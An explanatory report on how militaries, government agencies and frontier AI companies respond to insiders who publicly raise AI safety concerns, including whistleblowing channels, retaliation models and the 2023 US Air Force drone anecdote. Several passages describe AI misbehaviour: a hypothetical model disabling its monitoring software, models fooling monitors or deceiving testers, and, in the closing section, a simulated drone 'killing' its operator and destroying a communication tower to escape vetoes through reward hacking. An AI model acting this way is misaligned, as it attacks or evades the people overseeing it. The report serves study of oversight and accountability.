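# How institutions respond when insiders publicly voice AI safety concerns

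## Insiders, channels and the ways an institution can respond

People who build, test or operate artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes warn the public that the work is dangerous. They include soldiers, civil servants and employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They are insiders, meaning current or recent members of an institution who know its AI work first-hand. An insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower, though the legal definition is narrower and varies by statute. An institution has to respond to a public warning, if only by keeping quiet. Its response matters to outsiders who want to know whether the warning is true, and to colleagues with worries of their own who are watching what happens to the first person who spoke.

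### What outsiders cannot see

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), AI companies deliberately release most of what outsiders learn about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or under a legal duty. Employees are a less common source of this information.

The gap is especially wide for models that companies use internally to write code, run experiments or generate training data for the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report how long these models run without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tested if a model can fool its monitors, and roughly how many employees have access. No standard procedure exists for reporting any of this, though an engineer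 on the training team could probably provide half of it from memory.

Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the difference that access to unpublished material makes. METR is a non-profit third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that a company allows to examine its models or records for safety. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

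Insiders have made the same argument. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), signed in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, says that until governments oversee these companies effectively, staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signatories wanted more freedom to speak, so they had a stake in the claim, but Anthropic's statement supports their premise about hidden information. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) offers supporting evidence from other industries, citing an estimate that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The comparison applies only loosely to AI, because fraud is a crime with a settled definition and a paper trail, and many AI hazards have neither.

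Secrecy rules keep outsiders from learning about military and intelligence programmes more completely than about companies. A company can decide to publish a test result, but an officer on a classified programme may commit a crime by doing so. A journalist who hears a rumour about the classified test has no document to ask for.

### The routes open to an insider

An internal channel is any way to raise a concern within the institution. Public voice means stating the concern where outsiders can hear it, whether in the press, a talk, a social media post, an open letter or testimony. The routes below are ordered roughly by how much they expose the person, from least to most, though an anonymous tip to a reporter may expose someone less than a signed email to the board.

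Telling a manager is the easiest option and often the quickest, because a manager may be able to halt a test or change a plan the same afternoon. But the concern may also threaten the manager's own deadline. Raising concerns is the job of safety staff, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may therefore argue that such "duty speech" was routine work and not a legally protected disclosure.

A hotline or similar reporting system lets employees raise a concern outside their management line and leaves a record. Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers employees existing reporting channels with anonymity and protection from retaliation, meaning penalties for raising a concern. These protections do little for people who have not heard of them, and most insiders at frontier companies do not know whether their employer has an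 internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's interview page *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Ganz and Koch propose that the board run the channel, independently of executives and company lawyers, with monthly progress updates to the person who reported. Companies also have a selfish reason to build such channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that sturdy ones could in theory defuse disputes that otherwise spill into the media.

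Within a company, only the board can overrule the chief executive. An employee who takes a concern to the board has to bypass everyone who decides on their pay and promotion. Hilton and colleagues asked companies for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They did not expect boards to be enough, because the companies have financial incentives to avoid oversight. Armed forces and government agencies have no such board. The nearest American counterpart is an inspector general, an official inside the department with separate powers to investigate.

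Insiders who take a concern outside the company can first turn to regulators and legislatures, which can demand documents and change the rules. A hearing also puts the concern on a permanent public record. William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate hearing that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that the company alone would make responsible decisions about highly capable AI. The legal risk depends heavily on what the insider hands over. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a federal immunity for people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but it applies only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A report may also produce no visible result. According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), the US Securities and Exchange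 Commission, which runs one of the best-known whistleblower programmes, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people.

Outside evaluators, a newer audience, understand the technical claim better than most officials do, and some can publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the terms weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had pledged.

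Evaluators cannot order a company to do anything, and they depend on it for access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four participating companies could withdraw silently and redact non-public information, and METR's wish to keep good working relationships affected some of its judgement calls, including which redactions to contest. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. An insider who answers an evaluator's questions under a company agreement is doing ordinary work, but passing on documents without one can look like a leak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over an alleged disclosure of that sort, which they deny, according to press reports relayed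 by Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

The press and social media work fast and can move an institution that has ignored everything else. *Anonymous Sources*, a collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, covers 16 anonymous AI safety disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, most of which reached the public record mainly through journalists. After one Meta employee exposed an internal policy that let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children, the company revised it and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. But the risks to sources are high. Ganz and Koch call legal protection for public disclosure "unprecedented in the US" and do not recommend asking for it. Anonymity offers only limited protection. AIWI cites reporting that OpenAI built a custom version of ChatGPT to compare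 news stories with internal messages and work out who had had access to the leaked information. Speaking as part of a large group can also give sources some protection. An Axios report, relayed in Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), drew on more than two dozen people to describe doubts among Anthropic and OpenAI staff about releasing their strongest models, but readers of such a story cannot question its sources.

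Resigning with a statement removes the employer's most obvious threat, dismissal, and people tend to believe someone who has given something up to speak. The financial loss can be large. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he declined to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median engineer pay at Anthropic near $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, and add that foreign staff may lose their visas with their jobs. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in 2026 and made his case in an essay for The Atlantic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Because the field changes monthly, a former employee's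 knowledge of current models quickly goes out of date.

Insiders often try more than one channel. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, drawn from many industries, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% of the last reports went to someone outside it.

### Five responses

Suppose an engineer tells a newspaper that her company's new model twice switched off its monitoring software during tests. The company's possible responses fall into five types.

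- Retraction: the speaker or the institution withdraws the statement. *The engineer posts the next day that she misread the logs and that nothing of the kind happened.*
- Reframing: the institution lets the words stand but changes what they are said to mean. *A spokesman explains that she was describing a deliberately artificial exercise.*
- Discipline: the institution imposes dismissal, demotion, loss of access or another penalty on the speaker. *The company cuts off her access to the test servers and dismisses her a week later for an unauthorised interview.*
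- Endorsement: the institution says publicly that it agrees with the concern, whether or not it acts. *The chief executive says that she is right and that the problem worries him too.*
- No answer: the institution makes no public response to the concern. *The press office does not return calls.*

These responses can come at the same time and from different sources. In the best-known military example, a US Air Force officer withdrew his 2023 account of a simulated drone attacking its operator, while the service said his remarks had been taken out of context. A company may endorse a general worry about AI and, in the same week, fire the employee who raised a specific version of it. It may also tell its staff one thing and the public another.

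The label "retraction" covers both honest corrections and withdrawals made under pressure, and the published wording can be identical in both cases. Discipline is not always retaliation, since an employer may have a sound reason to dismiss someone who has also raised a concern. But the stated reason may also be a pretext that hides the real one.

### An incident, a process or a view

How well a response fits depends on what the insider said. Some concerns are about a specific incident or defect. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, reported that the company's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures, first internally and then to outsiders. According to AIWI's published case collection, Microsoft changed the product in response, and Jones still works there. The company can check a claim like this by running the same prompts and looking at the results, then fix the fault or show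 that there isn't one.

Other concerns are about a failing process. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days, a disclosure included in AIWI's anonymous collection. Such a complaint can be right even if nobody has been harmed. A useful response takes longer because fixing one bad test isn't enough, and the institution has to open its schedules, staffing and test records to someone independent.

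Some insiders voice a more general concern, that the technology is dangerous or that no company should decide alone how to build it. Saunders's testimony is largely of this kind. An investigation cannot settle such a concern. The institution can argue, agree or ignore it, and agreeing is easy if nothing has to change afterwards. A company therefore has a reason to treat a complaint about its own testing as a remark about AI in general.

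The law treats the three differently. Reports of illegal conduct are the best protected. California's main statute protects workers who report a violation to the government or within the company. LawAI gives the example of a tester who finds that a model can help someone make a bioweapon, but the company releases it anyway. If the release breaks no law, that statute does not protect the tester. Some laws also cover a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, and California's newer AI law, SB 53, covers certain catastrophic risks, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An incident or a broken process can sometimes meet such a test, but a general view will rarely be specific enough, even if the person who holds it is well informed.

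### What public cases leave out

Much of the evidence on how institutions respond comes from individual cases that researchers can study only once they become public, so it can be badly misleading. Suppose staff at one institution raise 1,000 concerns in a year, ten reach the press, and six of those ten speakers lose their jobs for it. A researcher working from news reports would find retaliation in 60% of cases. If nobody else suffered, the true rate would be 0.6%. If managers also quietly pushed out 200 people whose concerns never became public, and those people signed non-disparagement agreements, the true rate would be about 21%, but the news reports would be the same.

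Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, but they acknowledge the figure's limits. They sampled at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers, so their data contain famous people whose reports succeeded and nobody who gave up or stayed silent. The choice of lists affected the results. Only 13% of their whistleblowers sought anonymity, while 16 of the 22 cases that AIWI has published are anonymous. AIWI also reports that all six of its named cases had an impact on the company. However, it counts increased public scrutiny as impact, and a case that drew no scrutiny would probably not have been included in the collection.

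Even well-reported cases are hard to judge from outside because personnel files are closed. The employer may hold records that would justify a dismissal, or emails that would expose a pretext, but outsiders usually see neither unless a lawsuit brings them out. They have to rely on the accounts of two parties with something to lose. Former employees have reputations to protect and sometimes claims to pursue, and employers have investors, regulators and recruits to reassure. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the 2026 OpenAI dismissals produced a public letter on one side and an internal memo and press statement on the other. A grudge does not make a report false, and it often coexists with moral motives. Beri and Baker saw moral motives in at least 87% of their whistleblowers and grudges in at least a third.

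The people who compile cases can also bias the record. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review and endorse its case studies but did not contact the companies, so the collection is a good source on what insiders allege but a weaker one on why their employers acted as they did.

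## What theory predicts about critics and their employers

The cases that become public are a skewed sample, so it helps to work out what to expect before looking at them. For more than fifty years, economists and organisational researchers have studied the relationship between critics and their organisations, mostly with ordinary firms and public bodies in mind.

### Leaving or speaking

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they work for or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Easy exit weakens voice, partly because the people who care most about quality, and would have been the most forceful critics, leave first. Voice is also weak when nobody can leave, because management has little to fear from people who have to stay. AI researchers at frontier companies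 can leave easily, since a rival may hire them within weeks, while soldiers in the middle of a term of service mostly cannot.

In Hirschman's account, loyalty discourages people from leaving, which gives voice more time to work. It can also delay voice, because loyal members may be slow to notice a decline, and those who notice will probably try every internal channel before they call a reporter. Hirschman's own warning was about American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Few resigned in protest, and many stayed because they thought they could do more good inside, where their colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them.

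Hirschman saw that people who leave an organisation but remain exposed to the harm it causes have a reason to go on fighting from outside. Engineers who quit over a dangerous AI system are in this position, unlike diners who give up on a bad restaurant. Resignation and public criticism should therefore often go together when the danger extends beyond the organisation.

Hirschman (1974) decided that he had been too timid about voice in his book. He had treated speaking up as a burden, but some people experience it as a benefit when the public interest is at stake. Customers who would leave if a company's food tasted worse will speak up if it becomes a health hazard. He also thought that many people who seem apathetic are interested but hope somebody else will make the effort. Voice carries far more information than exit, which matters most when producers do not yet know how to make the product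 well. His examples were day care and psychiatric help, but the point applies at least as well to AI safety, where management learns only that someone was unhappy if an employee resigns without giving reasons.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turns these ideas into a game. Leaving hurts both sides, and leaders can prevent it by changing policy. Members also lose something by using voice, but it gets them a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves. If this model is right, critics have leverage roughly in proportion to the damage their departure would do, so a leading researcher has far more than a contractor, who has almost none. Unvested equity reduces a critic's leverage by making a threat to leave harder to believe.

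### How silence becomes normal

Sometimes a whole workforce keeps quiet about a problem that everyone can see. Morrison and Milliken call this "organizational silence" in *Sounds of Silence*, a summary of their 2000 article. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged staff to express opinions openly. Of the working MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. These figures are old and the students were a convenience sample, but the findings suggest that the experience is common.

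Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to managers' fear of bad news, especially from subordinates, because it seems less accurate and more threatening coming from them. They also point to managers' unstated beliefs that staff are self-interested, that the people at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Managers who think this way rarely ask for feedback and treat objections to a plan as resistance to change. Staff who feel shut out become less committed, which confirms the managers' low opinion of them.

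Staff then talk to one another about what happens to critics. If an employee criticises a policy and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion, some colleagues conclude that the criticism caused it. The story spreads, and before long everyone believes, perhaps wrongly, that the company punishes critics. Meanwhile, management hears no complaints and may assume that staff agree with its policies. Even if it later asks for honest opinions, Morrison and Milliken expect staff to be cynical about the change.

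### The insider's decision

A simple inequality describes the choice these employees face. An insider speaks if

*p* × *V* > *q* × *L* + *C*

Here *p* is how much speaking raises the chance of a better outcome, *V* is the value the insider places on that outcome, *q* is the chance of retaliation, and *L* is the loss retaliation would bring. *C* covers other downsides of speaking, such as legal fees, stress and lost friendships.

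Suppose an engineer finds that a safety test is faulty. The numbers here are invented, and amounts are in thousands of dollars. She would give up 300 to see the test fixed and thinks that speaking raises the chance of a fix by 10 percentage points, so the left side is 30. She puts the chance of retaliation, *q*, at 10%, the loss from it at 100 and the other costs at 10, so the right side is 20 and she speaks. Now suppose the test is just as faulty, but the company has just dismissed a colleague who complained, and she raises her estimate of *q* to 30%. The right side becomes 40, so she keeps quiet.

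One dismissal can silence many other potential critics. Imagine 100 engineers in her position who differ only in how much they care, with *V* spread evenly between 0 and 500. Before the dismissal, the 60 with a *V* above 200 speak. Afterwards the threshold is 400 and only 20 speak. If the dismissal also persuades them that speaking is less likely to work, so that *p* falls to 5%, the threshold is 800 and nobody speaks. When the threshold is 400, the 20 who speak are the ones who care most. Managers who hear only from them may conclude that critics are zealots, because the dismissal has scared off the moderate ones.

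Real stakes can be much higher, as Kokotajlo's nearly $2 million in equity shows. With a loss of that size and a 10% chance of retaliation, the right side is 210, and the engineer would speak only if she valued the fix at more than $2.1 million. Some people do speak despite such risks, which fits Hirschman's later argument, because *C* can be negative for a person who would be ashamed to stay silent. His point about waiting for others also fits, because if the engineer expects a colleague to report the fault anyway, her own *p* is close to zero, and the colleague may be reasoning the same way.

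She can also do this calculation separately for each channel. Suppose an anonymous tip to a reporter would raise the chance of a fix by 8 points, with a 5% chance of losing 200 and other losses of 12. The tip has an expected net gain of 2, and telling her manager has one of 10, so at first she tells her manager. If the company then fires someone for complaining internally, the expected net gain from telling her manager falls to minus 10, and the tip becomes her best choice. An employer that punishes internal critics may therefore get more leaks.

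### What the institution gains and loses

The institution has a similar decision to make. Silencing a critic pays if

*G* > *w* × *N* × *h* × *D*

*G* is today's gain, such as a bad headline avoided or a launch kept on schedule. *N* is the number of later reports that staff will not make. A share *h* of those reports would have revealed a real hazard that nothing else would catch in time, and the institution loses *D* from each such hazard. *w* is how much the decision-maker cares about those later losses.

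If reports fall from 60 to 20, as in the example above, *N* is 40. If one in twenty of those reports would have revealed a hazard, the institution misses two hazards and loses $3 million on each, or $6 million in total. If silencing the critic is worth $2 million, a patient institution should leave her alone. But an executive who expects to leave soon, and counts future losses at a quarter of their size, compares $2 million with $1.5 million and silences her. The result is the same if three-quarters of the damage falls on the public. The gain is also easier to see than the loss, because it is immediate and the missing reports were never written. This suggests that institutions will silence critics more often than their own long-term interest warrants.

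Silence can also be the more profitable choice for a patient institution. If its own testing catches almost everything, *h* might be one in two hundred, which puts the loss at only $0.6 million. The belief that management knows best is harmful here because it amounts to a low guess about *h*, and an organisation that receives few reports has little chance to find out that the guess is wrong.

Institutions also face what economists call a commitment problem. Before anyone reports a concern, an institution wants staff to believe that reporting is safe, so that they will come forward. Once someone has reported, the institution keeps the information even if it punishes them, and it is tempted to get rid of the person who embarrassed it. If staff expect this, they stay silent, and the institution loses their reports even if it would not have punished them.

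A patient institution can have enough reason to keep its promise when future reports are worth $6 million to it and silencing a critic is worth $2 million. But *G*, the gain from silencing a critic, might rise to $10 million in the week before a large funding round or during a war, and the institution would then break its promise. Pressure to meet a deadline may also make hazards more likely in those same weeks. An institution can bind itself more firmly by giving the decision to people who do not share in the gain, such as a court or an independent board committee, or by signing contract terms that employees can enforce. The arrangement has to hold when an awkward report comes in, so a hotline run by the executive whom the report criticises probably won't work.

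### How random inspections protect reporters

Even a well-meaning overseer who acts on a report can expose the person who made it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a game between a principal who wants to stop misconduct, an agent who may commit it, and a monitor who can report it. For example, the principal could be a safety inspector, the agent could be the head of a test laboratory, and the monitor could be an engineer there. The head cannot read the engineer's report, but he can see whether an inspection takes place and can credibly threaten to punish her if it does.

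Suppose the inspector never visits without a report and visits 90% of the time after one. An inspection then proves that the engineer talked. The head threatens to fire her if the inspector comes. She values an inspection at 20 and her job at 100, so she says nothing. The inspector receives no complaint and doesn't visit, so the head never has to carry out the threat.

Now suppose the inspector visits a random 30% of laboratories that have sent no report and 60% of those that have sent one. The head can no longer tell from a visit whether the engineer reported. To keep his threat credible, he would have to punish her after every inspection, even if she had kept quiet. Suppose punishing her costs him 40, because he has to replace a trained engineer and may face a lawsuit, and an inspection costs him 30. If the threat keeps her quiet, there is still a 30% chance of an inspection, so punishing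 her costs him 12 on average (30% of 40). The threat lowers the chance of an inspection from 60% to 30%, which saves him only 9 on average (30% of 30). He is therefore better off not making the threat, and she can report.

Whether the threat benefits the head depends on how much more likely a report makes an inspection. If the inspector visited 10% of quiet laboratories and 90% of those with a report, the head would lose 4 and gain 24 by making the threat, and the engineer would be silent again. With these numbers, the head benefits whenever a report makes an inspection more than about 2.3 times as likely. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise getting people to report first, then stepping up enforcement while keeping constant how much an intervention reveals about whether someone reported. The inspector could raise the two rates together to 45% and 90%, and the engineer would still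 report.

To protect insiders this way and still follow up every report, an inspector would have to visit at least 43% of the laboratories with no report, and many of those visits would find nothing. The protection also fails if he goes straight to a log file that only one engineer could have known about. Random inspection does little for insiders who speak publicly, since it can't hide a signature on an open letter. It helps there only indirectly, because fewer people need to go public if the internal channel or the regulator is safe to use.

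*Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, by Chassang and Zehnder, applies the same idea to staff surveys. A popular way to protect respondents is to have each one toss a coin in private and answer "yes" on heads, whatever the truth. Theory predicts that this fails, because frightened people can answer "no" anyway. Changing some answers after people give them works better, so that a recorded "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent complained. Laboratory experiments partly support this.

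### What a dismissal reveals

Suppose a company dismisses a critic three weeks after she talked to a newspaper. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the amount by which an observer should become more confident that this was retaliation. The numbers here are again invented. Picture 1,000 critics at similar companies. The observer starts out thinking that 20% of them, or 200, work for managers who would punish criticism, and that such managers dismiss 30% of their critics within a month. That makes 60 retaliatory dismissals. The other 800 critics work for managers who dismiss people only for real misconduct. If they dismiss 1% in the same month, that is 8 people, and retaliation explains 60 of the 68 dismissals, or 88%. If they dismiss 10%, that is 80 people, and the figure drops to 43%. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the managers who punish criticism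 dismiss nobody in the group for any other reason.)

The table gives the chance that a dismissal was retaliation for three starting beliefs about the manager.

| Share of other critics dismissed for real misconduct | Starting belief 5% | Starting belief 20% | Starting belief 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 88% | 97% |
| 10% | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| 30% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

In the bottom row, fair managers dismiss critics as often as vindictive ones do, so a dismissal gives observers no reason to change their beliefs.

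A misconduct rate of 1% may be too low for public critics, even though few employees lose their jobs for misconduct in any given month. Talking to a reporter often breaks a confidentiality rule that the company itself wrote. If the company forbids almost all outside discussion of its models, nearly every public critic has committed a breach, and the timing of a dismissal is much weaker evidence of the motive. Timing is also easy to manipulate, because a manager can wait six months before dismissing a critic. The company's treatment of other people who broke the same rule is better evidence. If it dismissed 30% of the critics but only 5% of the staff who leaked flattering news, the breach alone does not explain the dismissals.

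Colleagues rarely have such comparisons, so they tend to reason like the staff who heard about the lost promotion, and they may overestimate the danger. But even a 43% chance that the company punished the last critic may be more than enough to keep an employee quiet.

### The case for confidentiality

Employers have sound reasons to restrict what staff say in public, and the theoretical models above leave most of them out. One is security. An engineer who explains how an AI model evaded its monitoring software also tells attackers where the software fails. If she publishes the questions used to test the model, the next model may be trained on them, which would make the test useless. An officer who describes a weakness in a drone's targeting gives an enemy a chance to exploit it, and people who depend on the drone may die.

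Trade secrets can matter for safety as well as profit, because a leak that helps a less careful rival catch up may increase the danger the critic wanted to reduce.

Insiders also make mistakes. Suppose 20 employees see a strange but harmless test result, and each has an independent 5% chance of misreading it as dangerous. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If anyone may go public, the most alarmed person effectively decides for all 20, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. False alarms cost money and frighten people, and each one makes the public less likely to believe the next warning.

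Leaks can also silence colleagues. A researcher might write in an internal memo that a model seems to be deceiving its testers, but if she expects to read the memo in a newspaper, she may mention it over lunch instead or not at all. She is cautious for the same reason as an insider who fears retaliation, except that the threat comes from a colleague. An institution where people can argue frankly in private may well find more hazards than one where everything gets out. There is also a constitutional argument against public dissent by soldiers and civil servants. Elected leaders answer to voters for policy, and officials who campaign against it in public are using a position that the voters did not give them for that purpose.

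These arguments are strong, but they mostly concern what people disclose and to whom. They are good reasons not to publish the details of an attack, but they give little reason to oppose a confidential report to a regulator that can keep secrets. They do not justify a non-disparagement agreement that forbids a former employee from expressing opinions that reveal no secrets. The false-alarm argument also applies in reverse, because if nobody may speak without management's consent, the least alarmed person may end up deciding for everyone, and managers with a launch to protect have reasons not to be alarmed. Confidentiality is much easier to defend when internal channels for raising concerns work, but outsiders usually can't check whether they do.

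### Predictions for armed forces, agencies and companies

Members of the armed forces risk a great deal by speaking out, since disclosing classified information can mean prison, and they usually cannot just resign. The services also have tall hierarchies and a strong emphasis on control, both of which Morrison and Milliken associate with silence. Theory therefore predicts that few serving members will speak publicly, and that those who do will mostly be senior people with permission. Retired officers should be freer to speak. When a serving member says something awkward, retraction and reframing should be more common than open punishment, because they are easy when the speaker is still under orders and outsiders cannot see the records. If armed forces often confirmed specific defects in weapons they were still using, that would count against this prediction.

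Civilian agencies have no investors and fewer direct rivals, but they work for politicians whose programmes may be at stake. Theory therefore predicts that an official who criticises a programme of the current government will face discipline more often than one who criticises a programme inherited from its opponents, and the second official may even get an endorsement. Researchers could test this by comparing how the same agency responds to similar criticisms before and after a change of government. Where employment protections make dismissal slow, agencies are likely to rely more on reassigning critics and removing their access.

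AI companies compete for investors and for scarce researchers, who can leave easily. Theory predicts that these companies will often endorse general warnings about AI, because agreeing does them little harm and may help with recruitment and regulators. They should respond more harshly to specific disclosures about their own products, especially shortly before a funding round or a major launch. By Gehlbach's logic, they should also treat a hard-to-replace researcher more gently than a contractor who did the same thing. Evidence that companies punish general and specific criticism equally often would count against the theory. The prediction is less clear for a company that markets itself on safety, because both visible retaliation and a credible account of a failed safety test would damage its reputation more than a competitor's.

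At all three kinds of institution, internal reports should fall after a visible punishment, and a larger share of the remaining reports should be anonymous or go straight to outsiders. A fall in reports is weak evidence by itself that staff are staying silent, because an institution that has become safer will also receive fewer. But if reports fall while the numbers of accidents and of faults discovered by outsiders hold steady or rise, staff are probably keeping hazards to themselves.

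## Case reports from armed forces

The best-documented military case is that of Colonel Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force test pilot who told a London conference in May 2023 about a drone that killed its own operator in a simulation. He withdrew the story within ten days. Hamilton was an unusual critic because he ran the Air Force's AI testing, supported the technology, and accused nobody of wrongdoing. His case is therefore better evidence of how a service handles an awkward remark from a loyal officer than of how it treats a whistleblower.

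### The talk and its aftermath

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held its Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit on 23 and 24 May. Hamilton attended as the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He also commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing drones and autonomous aircraft. He had already warned about AI in a 2022 interview, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*, calling it a tool that would be "our downfall" if addressed improperly.

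Two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, published a long summary of the conference on 26 May, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. They devoted a few paragraphs to Hamilton, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, was already here. By their account, he described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. The drone then "killed the operator," Hamilton said. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

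The story describes a known weakness of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys and the operator vetoes three strikes. An obedient drone scores 70, and one that kills the operator first scores 100. If the designers then deduct 50 points for killing the operator, that plan scores 50, which is less than the drone would score by obeying. Destroying the tower still scores 100, because the designers have penalised only one way of escaping the veto, and the drone still scores more if it escapes the veto another way.

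Few people noticed the story for the first five days. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI took the...* traces its spread to 31 May, when social media accounts began posting screenshots, many without mentioning that the drone and its victim were simulated. News outlets followed the next day. One article got tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4.

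That article was Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, which has time-stamped updates. At 8.37 pm on 1 June, Vice put quotation marks around "kills". At 12.55 am it added that the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and at 7.30 am that Colonel Hamilton said he had misspoken. These are the times of Vice's edits, not of the statements, but they suggest that the Air Force contradicted Hamilton before he publicly corrected himself.

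### What Hamilton withdrew

The society left its original text online and added a note on 2 June. The two versions differ as follows.

| | Summary of 26 May | Note of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "one simulated test" | a hypothetical "thought experiment" |
| Who was behind it | "We were training it in simulation" | someone "outside the military" |
| Air Force testing | at least one simulation, by implication | no weaponised AI tested in this way, "real or simulated" |
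| Whether it could happen | it had, in simulation | "a plausible outcome" |
| The lesson | nobody should discuss AI without discussing ethics | AI poses "real-world challenges", and the Air Force is committed to developing it ethically |

Hamilton retracted his account of the simulation but still warned of the hazard. He went further than he needed to, saying that the Air Force would not have to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. Stratton and Kehrt, reporting for The War Horse, a military news site, noted that this left open the possibility of such a scenario.

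Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek instead said that Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", as quoted in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023). Her statement reframes the comments, whereas Hamilton's retracts them, and the two are hard to reconcile. If he misspoke, his words were wrong in any context. If his words were taken out of context, the full talk should have made clear that he was describing a hypothetical, but nothing in the quotations that Robinson and Bridgewater published indicates this. "Anecdotal" is also an odd word for something that never happened. Stefanek told other outlets more clearly that the story was a thought experiment and not a simulation.

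### Correction or burial

Most of the technical evidence suggests that the correction was honest. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on autonomous weapons, was sceptical from the start. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled...* (2023), he said that systems trained by reinforcement learning often do surprising things, but they rarely understand their situation and turn on their controller. More often, they follow an instruction literally or exploit a loophole in the scoring. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game before the last brick fell so that it never lost.

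The War Zone also asked how the drone could have attacked its operator if it needed human approval for every strike. The simulation would also have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy. A team looking for this fault might build such a simulation, but a team training a drone to hit missile sites would have little reason to. The story also resembles older thought experiments about machines that remove anyone who blocks their goal, so it could plausibly have come from outside the military.

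Hamilton's original wording gives some reason to doubt the denial. He said "we" and described a sequence of training, failure, a fix and a second failure, which is how an engineer reports a result. Jabberwocking's blog post *When AI goes rogue* called the change "very peculiar", because the correction removed both the training and the simulation and left a thought experiment with an outcome so obvious that it had hardly any point. The denial was also hard to check. The War Zone doubted how much the headquarters press office would know about a small virtual test at Eglin. Full Fact reported in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, or find out where the thought experiment came from. Naming a person or citing a document as its source would have taken little effort and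 settled much of the doubt.

The correction is still probably true. The story makes more sense as a hypothetical than as a real test, which would have been technically awkward, and people telling a story on stage sometimes say "we trained" when they mean "imagine that we trained". But even a true correction can lead people to ignore a warning if the institution says nothing more after correcting the error.

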